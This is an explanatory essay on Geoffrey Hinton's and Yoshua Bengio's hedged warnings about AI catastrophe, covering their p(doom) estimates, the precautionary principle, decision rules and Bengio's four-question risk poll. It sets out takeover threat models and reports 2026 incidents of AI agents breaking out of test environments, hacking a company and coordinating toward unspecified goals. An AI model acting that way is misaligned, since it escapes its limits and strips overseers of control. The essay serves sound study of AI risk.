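# Uncertainty and precaution in Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI catastrophe

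## Who gave the warnings, and the ideas needed to follow them

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research helped create deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Engineers using this method train a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units until the network does its task well. Since 2023 both men have publicly warned that AI might escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. They say nobody knows whether this will happen, give wide or tentative probabilities, and argue that ignorance about so large a harm is itself a reason for caution. Warnings like theirs, which include a statement of their own uncertainty, are called hedged warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, goes further than either man and calls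 human extinction nearly certain unless AI development stops.

### Three prize-winners who disagree

*Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Hinton started graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when the idea of building intelligence from neural networks was in disrepute. Much of his reputation rests on back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to a network's error so that training can correct it. He is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, was a vice president at Google until May 2023, and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

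Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. In November 2026, CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* described him as the most cited scientist alive. His work on "attention", a way for a network to weigh which parts of its input matter most, led to the transformer, the design used in ChatGPT and similar language models. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build trustworthy AI. It has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

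Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he rejects their concern. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and that he thinks large language models are a dead end. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed a run of incidents with runaway AI agents on bad engineering by the companies. All three men know about as much as anyone about how neural networks work, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a technical fact that one of them has missed, and a reader can't settle it by asking which of them is the expert.

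### What changed in 2023

Before 2023 neither Hinton nor Bengio treated the danger as urgent, because both thought human-level AI was far off. Hinton had put it "30 to 50 years or even longer away" in a remark to *The New York Times* quoted in TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech*. He told Lazarus of *The Spectator* that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the machines that imitated them.

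He gave up that belief because of how digital systems learn. Many identical copies of a model can run on different computers. When one copy learns something, the others can have it too, because what it learned is stored as numbers that can be copied. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said at a conference in May 2023, as reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. People have to teach one another through language, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Hinton also compared the brain, which has some 100 trillion connections, with the models of 2023, which had at most about one trillion. Yet he said that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and he suggested that perhaps its learning algorithm was better than ours. "I have suddenly switched my views,"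 he said in an interview quoted in Hamilton's *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (2023). He resigned from Google so that he could talk about the dangers without weighing the effect on the company.

Bengio described how his view changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more than its failures had. Then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add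 to neural networks, probably because of more computing power and data rather than any new principle. He revised his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, a figure that refers to timing and not to the chance of catastrophe. He then read more of the research on AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

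Both men changed their minds in 2023 because AI systems had become surprisingly capable, which brought a long-argued danger close enough to matter. Neither had found a new argument for it. Their reversals are some evidence for the danger, since both had careers and reputations tied to the opposite view. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) described his earlier position as "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved. But people can also over-correct after a shock, and Bengio wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

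### MIRI and the older concern

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that the difficulty of giving such a system goals that match human values stood in the way. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. The organisation turned most of its research to it, took its present name in 2013, and spent the next five years on the mathematics it thought a solution would need. According to MIRI, by 2020 its leaders no longer expected that work, or anyone else's, to succeed in time.

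In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, nominally an April Fool's joke, announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that survival was "unattainable". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and became alarmed because research on AI capabilities had gone much better than they expected, while MIRI grew pessimistic because safety research, including its own, had gone badly.

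### The argument both camps share

Underneath the difference in confidence lies one argument, and it runs in a few steps.

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system will probably pursue goals, though "goal" here doesn't imply feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a chess program, which defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win. Training rewards success, and behaviour that steers towards a result tends to succeed. Companies also have a commercial reason to want such systems, because an assistant that can carry out a long task by itself is worth more than one that only answers questions.

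Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings. Hinton worried in 2023 that an AI able to set its own subgoals would "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal". In September 2026 he gave the example of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the simplest method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. But Hinton told *The Atlantic* that a benevolent system much cleverer than people might still take control away from them, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

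Nobody knows how to guarantee what goals an AI system will have. Engineers choose a training method rather than writing the goals in code, and training sets billions of numbers that no one can read as a list of goals. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". If a system more capable than its makers ends up with the wrong goals, they may lose control of it, meaning that they cannot correct or stop it. The philosopher Karina Vold compared this with the position of gorillas in an interview with Mannie (2023). Humans are only somewhat cleverer than gorillas, and that was enough for humans to decide whether gorillas live or die.

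These steps establish that a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is. Getting from "nobody can guarantee the goals" to "the goals will be lethal" takes further premises, and the camps disagree about them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that anything like current methods will produce alien goals, and that people would lose the conflict that followed. Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that people may manage to keep smarter systems benevolent, "but maybe not." Kraus (2025) reviewed the MIRI book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and thought three questions were still open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people will do before one exists.

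LeCun rejects the argument at an earlier step. He said the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly built enclosures. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, described the same summer's incidents as agents coordinating "toward goals nobody had specified". Both descriptions can be partly true, since an agent may pick up an unwanted subgoal while pursuing an assigned task. This is roughly what one would expect from Hinton's argument, but also from carelessly built enclosures, so the incidents alone do not show which explanation is right.

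### What p(doom) measures

People in the field often summarize their view as a p(doom), a stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Two such figures may seem comparable even when they are estimates of different things.

Take two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben. Anna says 90 per cent and Ben says 30. But Anna means the chance of catastrophe if governments pass no new regulation, which makes hers a conditional estimate. She also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will regulate, and that the risk would then fall to 5 per cent. Her overall figure is

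0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%,

which is practically the same as Ben's. Now suppose that Ben was counting futures in which people survive but lose all say over their affairs, while Anna meant extinction alone. Then Anna is the more pessimistic of the two after all, because her 30 per cent covers fewer outcomes. And if Ben had only the next ten years in mind while Anna set no time limit, the order could flip again. Nobody can rank the two until the outcome, the period and the conditions match.

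The problem also arises with real people's estimates. MIRI reported that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%", but that figure assumes no aggressive policy response in the near term. It can't simply be compared with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent as though both were answers to the same question.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding what to do when nobody can give a reliable estimate of the risk. It comes from environmental policy. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." measures to prevent it.

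This is a weak form of the principle. It rules out unfinished science as an excuse for delay, but it does not require anyone to ban anything. The declaration covers only "cost-effective" measures, so a government may still decline one that costs too much for what it would achieve. The burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence, stays largely with those who want the precaution.

A strong form moves that burden to developers, who may not release a technology until they have shown that it is safe. Drug regulation already works roughly this way, and Hinton told *The Atlantic* that US senators had responded well to the comparison. The usual objection is that nobody can prove a new thing harmless, so applying the rule strictly would block useful inventions along with dangerous ones. For superintelligence, the fact that no one can show a system is safe might be a fault in the rule or the best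 reason for having it. It matters a good deal which form Bengio needs when he argues that uncertainty calls for precaution.

### Expected value and the worst case

The precautionary principle does not specify how much caution is enough. Two rules from decision theory are more precise, and an example shows where they differ. Suppose a government can let a company build a powerful AI now, or make it wait for better safety methods. The numbers stand for how good or bad each result would be.

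| | Building would go well | Building would go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Wait | +20 | +20 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the chance that building goes badly is 5 per cent, building now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting has an expected value of 20, so the government should build. At 10 per cent, the expected value of building falls to −10, and the government should wait. The better choice changes from building to waiting at about 7.3 per cent, so under this rule, people who disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent will also disagree about whether to build.

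The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, needs no probabilities. The government compares the worst result of each option, here −1,000 and +20, and picks the option with the better worst result, which is to wait. It would also wait if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, and most people find that hard to accept. The table also makes the rule look better than it is by giving waiting no bad outcome. In practice, delay could lead to deaths that new medicines would have prevented, or let a more reckless developer take the lead.

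The two rules agree more often as the possible loss grows. If −1,000,000 replaces −1,000 in the table, as a crude stand-in for extinction, building has a lower expected value than waiting once the chance of disaster exceeds roughly 1 in 12,500. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite improbable can therefore favour strong measures on expected-value grounds. This conclusion depends on how bad they think extinction would be and on whether waiting would lower the risk.

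### Unlikely and uncertain

People in this debate often use "unlikely" and "uncertain" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. If you have counted 5 black balls in a bag of 100, drawing a black one is unlikely, and you know how unlikely. The chance of drawing a black ball from a bag whose contents you have never seen is uncertain, and could be 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

In 2023, Vold signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though she thought it "much more likely that everything's going to be fine". Hinton instead said, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen". Bengio attributed this ignorance to people having no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and so no statistics on what is safe.

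The difference affects decisions. In the first table, the government should wait if the risk is above 7.3 per cent. If its advisers think the true risk is either 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and consider the two equally plausible, the average is 15.5 per cent. The government should therefore wait, even though there is an even chance that the risk is only 1 per cent. It could also gain from finding out which figure is right before it commits itself, whereas the odds for the bag of counted balls are already known. So a lack of proof that AI is dangerous does not make the danger small. People who share Hinton's worry sometimes overlook that being unable to rule out a catastrophe does not make it probable.

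### The cases in order of date

- March 2023: Bengio signs an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google, and he and Bengio sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- From 2023: Bengio breaks the risk into four questions and argues that uncertainty calls for precaution.
- December 2024: Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent.
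- January 2025: the first full International AI Safety Report appears, with Bengio as chair.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- September 2026: Hinton briefs US senators behind closed doors.
- Autumn 2026: Bengio briefs the United Nations Security Council on the recent incidents.
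- October 2026: Hinton joins 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported.

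## Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent

At first, Hinton warned the public without giving a number. In a CBS interview published in March 2023, while he still worked at Google, Brook Silva-Braga asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed and put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, adding only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. In May he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, as Fortune (2023) reported. That October he described his main message as "enormous uncertainty" on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, as quoted in the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

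By the middle of 2024 he had settled on 10 to 20 per cent. He has repeated that range many times since, though not always for the same outcome or the same period.

| Date | Occasion | Chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | 0–100% | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| June 2024 | Session with METR, a testing organisation | own view above 50%; 10–20% allowing for others | "existential threat" | none |
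| December 2024 | BBC radio interview | 10–20% | extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | *CBS Saturday Morning* | 10–20% | AI takes over | none |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* podcast | 10–20% | AI wipes us out | none |
| July 2025 | AI for Good summit | about 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | about 10% | extinction | 10 years |
| October 2026 | *Guardian* interview | defends 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | coming decades |
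| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | "a significant chance" | extermination | none |

### The period got shorter

Hinton had already given the range of 10 to 20 per cent six months before press reports in December 2024 treated it as an increase on his earlier estimate of 10 per cent. He began his December answer with "Not really", but allowed that the risk had, "if anything", gone up.

The period Hinton's estimate covers has changed more than the percentage. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson suggested to him 20 per cent over the next 20 years. Hinton replied, "More or less, yes," and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings", according to the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

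In September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hinton answered that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted this answer but also reported that he had endorsed a chance of "over 10%", which is more than he said. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 per cent. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in 10 or less.

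A 10 per cent risk over ten years can be much worse than a 10 per cent risk over thirty. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of getting through three decades would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the thirty-year risk would be about 27 per cent. That is above the range Hinton gave in December 2024. His remarks fit a risk spread evenly in this way, but they also fit one that falls mostly around the arrival of superintelligence. In that case, if he now expects superintelligence sooner, the total risk could be unchanged.

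### Taking over and wiping out

On CBS in April 2025, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that "these things will take over", as Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. CBS News also described the outcome as a loss of control in its headline, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. TechSpot's report of the interview opened with AI "taking control away from humans", but a few paragraphs later it referred to an "extinction-level event". In another article, Fortune gave the 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of AI "wiping out humans after the development of superintelligence". That wording changes the outcome from takeover to extinction and makes the estimate conditional on superintelligence being developed.

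Hinton is partly responsible for this confusion. Two months after the CBS interview, he told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that he often said there was a "10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Takeover and extinction can have the same probability only if every takeover ends in extinction. Hinton doesn't believe that, since he thinks even a benevolent superintelligence might take control.

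The same person can give very different probabilities to different AI catastrophes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then at 46 per cent. Hinton's own probabilities for such outcomes may differ as much, so it is safer to read his figure as a rough chance of something terrible than as an estimate of extinction.

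### How he arrived at the number

Hinton explained the range most fully in a question-and-answer session with METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. PrivacyTools lists the recording under 27 June 2024. He said he actually put the existential threat above 50 per cent, but did not give that as his estimate because other people thought it was lower. He said a plausible figure that took account of "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20 per cent.

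The well-known figure of 10 to 20 per cent is a compromise between Hinton's own estimate at the time, which was more than 50 per cent, and his colleagues' views. People who quote him usually give only one of the two figures. Most newspapers print the 10 to 20. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes only the "more than 50 percent". Each quotation is accurate, but a reader who sees just one will misjudge either what Hinton believed or what he was willing to recommend that others believe.

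In 2025 Hinton accounted for the range differently, telling CBS that it was a "wild guess" and that the experts could agree only on a probability "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He told Bartlett that 10 to 20 per cent was "just gut". He said that people were still building these systems and were ingenious, so with enough research they might find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them.

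This doesn't fit easily with what he said at METR, where his own view was above 50 per cent and he came down to 10 to 20 out of respect for others, not because of a gut feeling. Perhaps his own view had fallen by 2025, or perhaps he had grown so used to the compromise that it felt like his own view. The 2025 explanation also makes the figure depend on what people do next. If he is 80 to 90 per cent optimistic partly because "enough smart people" will do the research, then the risk would be higher if they don't.

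Yudkowsky and Soares object to single p(doom) figures for a related reason. A high figure might mean that people can't prevent a catastrophe, or that they could but won't, and those call for different reactions. The two writers would prefer a separate probability for each way society might respond. Hinton's range would also be more useful in that form.

In the same conversation with Bartlett, Hinton placed himself between LeCun and Yudkowsky, calling both their positions "extreme". LeCun, who was once a postdoctoral researcher with him, thinks humans will always stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Yudkowsky is confident that AI will kill everyone. Asked to bet, Hinton said the probability was somewhere in between, and that he didn't know where. His complaint about their confidence is reasonable, since neither man has any statistics on machines smarter than people. But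 it doesn't show that the truth lies in the middle, because one of them could be right even if nobody yet has good grounds to be sure.

### Pooling opinions by arithmetic

Hinton gave no formula for combining his view with other people's, and he probably didn't use one. An example is still useful, because a pooled estimate depends heavily on the pooling method and on whose views it includes.

Suppose one person puts the risk at 50 per cent and another at 1 per cent. The obvious method is to take the average:

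(50 + 1) ÷ 2 = 25.5%.

Some forecasters prefer to work with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

1. An estimate of 50 per cent gives odds of 50 ÷ 50 = 1. An estimate of 1 per cent gives odds of 1 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.0101.
2. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(1 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.1005.
3. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005 ≈ 9%.

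From the same two people's estimates, the second method gives barely a third of the first result. The average treats a drop from 2 per cent to 1 as the same small change as a drop from 51 to 50. In odds, going from 2 per cent to 1 is roughly a halving, so a confident sceptic pulls the result down much further.

Adding a pessimist who estimates 95 per cent raises the average to (50 + 1 + 95) ÷ 3 ≈ 49%. For the other method, 95 per cent gives odds of 95 ÷ 5 = 19. With three people, the combined odds are the cube root of the product of their odds, ∛(1 × 0.0101 × 19) ≈ 0.577, which converts to a probability of 0.577 ÷ 1.577 ≈ 37%.

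| Estimates pooled | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 1 | 25.5% | 9% |
| 50, 1, 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 50, 1, 95 | 49% | 37% |
| 50, 1, 99.999 | 50% | 91% |

The last row is based on a mistake Hinton made at METR, where he put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999 per cent. The If Anyone Builds It page has a correction, which states that this figure "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Replacing 95 per cent with 99.999 hardly affects the average, but it raises the result of the odds method from 37 per cent to 91. Anyone who pools odds therefore needs to know accurately what the most confident people in the group think.

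We can't tell from the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent which method Hinton used. A plain average falls within that range if there are two sceptics at 1 per cent for every person at 50 per cent. The odds method gives 11 per cent for one sceptic at 1 per cent and one worried person at 60 per cent. The example does rule out Hinton having given Yudkowsky the same weight as himself and a single sceptic, since either method would then have produced an estimate well above 20 per cent.

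Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. JLW Newsletter (2026) reported a mean answer of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Hinton's range includes the mean but not the median. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Expert opinion can therefore be reported as 5 or 16 per cent depending on which statistic is used, and few people hear about that choice.

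### Should he have deferred?

There is a good argument for pooling estimates, as Hinton did. When people of similar ability look at similar evidence and disagree, each has some reason to suspect a personal error. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so pooling them will cancel part of the error. Hinton's forecasting record also gives him reason to discount his own hunch of 50 per cent. He predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and told Thompson in 2025 that he had been "wrong by about a factor of three". He made the opposite mistake about human-level AI, which he expected decades too late.

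But pooling works less well when the errors aren't independent. AI researchers read the same papers, talk to one another and often have money or reputation at stake in the same technology, so they may all be wrong in the same way. "Everybody I know" is also an odd sample, and Hinton's estimate would have been different if he had spent his career among safety researchers, or among engineers at Meta.

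Deference also hides the speaker's own view. Hinton's figure already has his colleagues' opinions mixed into it, so readers learn little from it about what he has concluded from fifty years of work on neural networks. If everyone defers, the same opinions get counted several times.

Imagine three researchers whose private estimates are 50, 1 and 50 per cent. The first averages her view with the second's and announces 25.5. The second sticks to 1. The third then tries to take account of everyone and averages his own 50 with the two public figures:

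(50 + 25.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 25.5%.

The average of the three private views is about 34 per cent. The third researcher got a lower answer because he counted the sceptic's 1 per cent twice, once under the sceptic's name and once inside the first researcher's figure. This gave the sceptic half the total weight instead of a third. Worse, the public sees two scientists who have both said 25.5 per cent, and may take this for independent confirmation. Bengio's 20 per cent and Hinton's 10 to 20 may not be independent either, because Bengio is presumably among the people Hinton knows.

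The problem began when Hinton and those quoting him left out the first number. Giving both numbers and explaining how one led to the other, as he did at METR, easily fixes it.

### How much depends on the exact figure

Some decisions are the same whether the chance is 10 per cent or 50. In the earlier example of a government choosing between building a powerful AI and waiting, waiting was better at both probabilities. When the loss was large enough to represent extinction, waiting was better even at probabilities far below 1 per cent, the low end of the range on which Hinton says experts agree. If the stakes are that high and waiting does reduce the risk, his argument for caution requires only that the risk isn't tiny.

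Hinton defended his estimate in October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed it as "not grounded on science". Hinton said he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He told the *Guardian*, as Constantin reported, that if you heard a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

Huang is right that no scientific method produced the number, and Hinton says so himself. That isn't a reason to replace it with a lower one. The bus analogy is less convincing. A passenger who refuses to board loses very little, because they can walk or wait for the next bus. Refusing advanced AI would mean giving up the medical and scientific benefits that Hinton also expects, and no single person, company or country can refuse on behalf of everyone. Hinton knows this, and has said for years that humanity will develop it.

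### Why he thinks development will continue, and what he wants

In 2023 Hinton called the development of AI "inevitable" under capitalism or given competition between countries like the United States and China, according to MIT Sloan. He told Bartlett that an atomic bomb was good for only one thing, whereas AI will be useful in healthcare, education and nearly every industry that has data. He said it is also good for "battle robots", so countries that sell weapons won't want to stop it. He pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses, and concluded that governments are willing to regulate companies but not themselves.

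Hinton doesn't expect AI development to stop, so he wants far more effort to go into making it safe. He has asked companies to use about a third of their computing power for safety research, instead of the tiny fraction he says they use now. At the AI for Good summit he proposed international institutes to study how to train benevolent AI. He thinks rival governments could cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over, and in 2023 he said everyone was "in the same boat". He has also asked for measures against narrower dangers, such as having companies that make DNA to order check that a customer's sequence isn't dangerous.

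Hinton told Bartlett that companies have a legal duty to pursue profit, so governments need regulations that stop them from earning it in harmful ways. He complained to CBS that the big firms were lobbying for less regulation when there was "hardly any" already, and said the public would have to put pressure on governments.

By autumn 2026 he had become more specific. Ma reported that he told *The Atlantic* the government must have independent evaluators to test models. In an October interview with Nayeema Raza, he argued that developers should have to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of that conversation, he thought only one or two years might be left to set up such a system, and he still insisted that AI neither could nor should stop.

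Those two positions are harder to combine than he suggests. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But drug-style approval is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Hinton himself thinks nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe. If he is right, an honest regulator would have to refuse permission for the most powerful systems until somebody finds out how, and regulation would act as a brake on them.

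### "Maternal instincts"

In 2025 Hinton also proposed that research should aim to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. In 2023 he had already hoped that people could keep smarter machines "caring much more about people than they care about themselves". In December 2024 he said he knew of almost no cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, apart from a baby and its mother. He said evolution had put a lot of work into letting the baby control the mother.

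Hinton's proposal is based on this exception. He doubts that people can keep commanding something much cleverer than they are, so he would rather make AI want them to flourish than rely on the obedient assistant many people imagine when they think of safe AI. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao described the future Hinton has in mind as one built "not on dominance, but on care". A mother could easily overpower her baby, but she looks after it because she cares what happens to it. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about people wouldn't need restraining.

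This answer to the danger is incomplete because it describes the goal an AI ought to have but not how to give it that goal. Nobody can yet guarantee that training will produce a particular goal, including care for people. The comparison with evolution isn't very encouraging either. Even after an enormous number of generations, evolution still produced some mothers who neglect their children, and developers might get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

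A baby can make its mother get up at night, but the mother decides where they live and what the baby may touch. If Hinton's plan succeeded, people would likewise be safe and cared for but no longer in charge. That outcome would count as the event he was warning about in the version of his estimate in which AI "takes over", but it would avoid the event in the version in which AI "wipes us out".

By September 2026 Hinton saw little sign of progress towards AI whose main concern was human well-being. If AI became more intelligent and had that concern, he told *The Atlantic*, "then maybe we're safer". He said its main concern at present was to achieve whatever goal people gave it.

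Hinton grew more pessimistic that autumn. In TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*, from early November, he wondered whether humanity should have developed AI at all, and thought it might take a serious incident before governments regulated it properly. Later that month Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI development. This is a change of emphasis from his steering-wheel remark in September, though it doesn't contradict his belief that nobody will stop AI altogether. When Kennedy asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance", and that people could still do many things to prevent it but were not trying nearly hard enough.

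## Bengio's four questions for estimating the risk

Hinton got his 10 to 20 per cent by moving a private hunch towards his colleagues' opinions, while Bengio broke the question into parts. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a June 2023 post on his website, Bengio suggested estimating the chances of a few better-defined events that could lead to catastrophe, instead of trying to predict catastrophe directly. He turned these into a poll of four statements, invited everyone to take it, especially people with relevant expertise, and supplied a formula for combining the four answers into a single risk.

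### The poll

Slightly shortened, the statements are:

- A: Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: Someone will intentionally tell such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: Someone will give such a system instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
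- D: People will be able to protect themselves from catastrophe with existing defences.

By "superhuman" Bengio meant better than humans at a vast array of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

All four statements assume that society makes no relevant change to its regulations. B and C also assume that A has come true, and D assumes A together with at least one of B and C. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities. Somebody who sees only a 1 per cent chance of cheap superhuman AI by 2033 should still answer B as though it had arrived, and estimate how likely it is that at least one person would tell it to do something monstrous if thousands of companies could afford such a system. Bengio thought it would take only a few people with violent or misguided intentions. He mentioned Chaos-GPT, a joke which had shown that a user could simply instruct an AI to destroy humanity.

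If PA is the probability of A, and so on, the formula is

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

Suppose a person answers 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

1. The chance that nobody gives a catastrophic order is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The chance that nobody sets a misaligned system loose is also 0.7. The chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
2. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.
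3. Existing defences work with a probability of 0.2, so they fail with a probability of 0.8.
4. The risk is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.204, or about 20 per cent.

Here is the same calculation for a more relaxed person and a more worried one:

| | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | about 1% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 20% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | about 78% |

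None of these answers is silly taken one at a time, yet the highest risk is nearly 70 times the lowest. Moderate disagreements multiply.

The poll also helps people find out what they disagree about. If the middle person adopts the relaxed person's confidence in existing defences and changes nothing else, the risk drops from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Adopting only the relaxed person's answer to A has almost the same effect. But the first change would depend on evidence about cybersecurity and disease control, and the second on evidence about the speed of AI research. LeCun's published views amount to low answers to A and C. A debate between him and Bengio about those two statements would be more productive than one about whether the risk is 20 per cent or zero.

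### What the formula assumes

The middle part of the formula treats B and C as independent once A is true, but they probably aren't, because lax control over who can use the most powerful systems would make both malice and carelessness more likely. If B and C always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 instead of 0.51, and the middle person's risk would fall to 12 per cent. If they never occurred together, the chance would be 0.6 and the risk 24 per cent. Bengio said the formula was approximate, and this error is small compared with the disagreements about the inputs.

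The assumption about regulation matters more. Bengio described the result as the risk under a "status-quo scenario", in which nobody takes the danger seriously enough ahead of time. The estimate would be lower for anyone who expects governments to act, as would Anna's 90 per cent in the earlier example. Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost the same factor.

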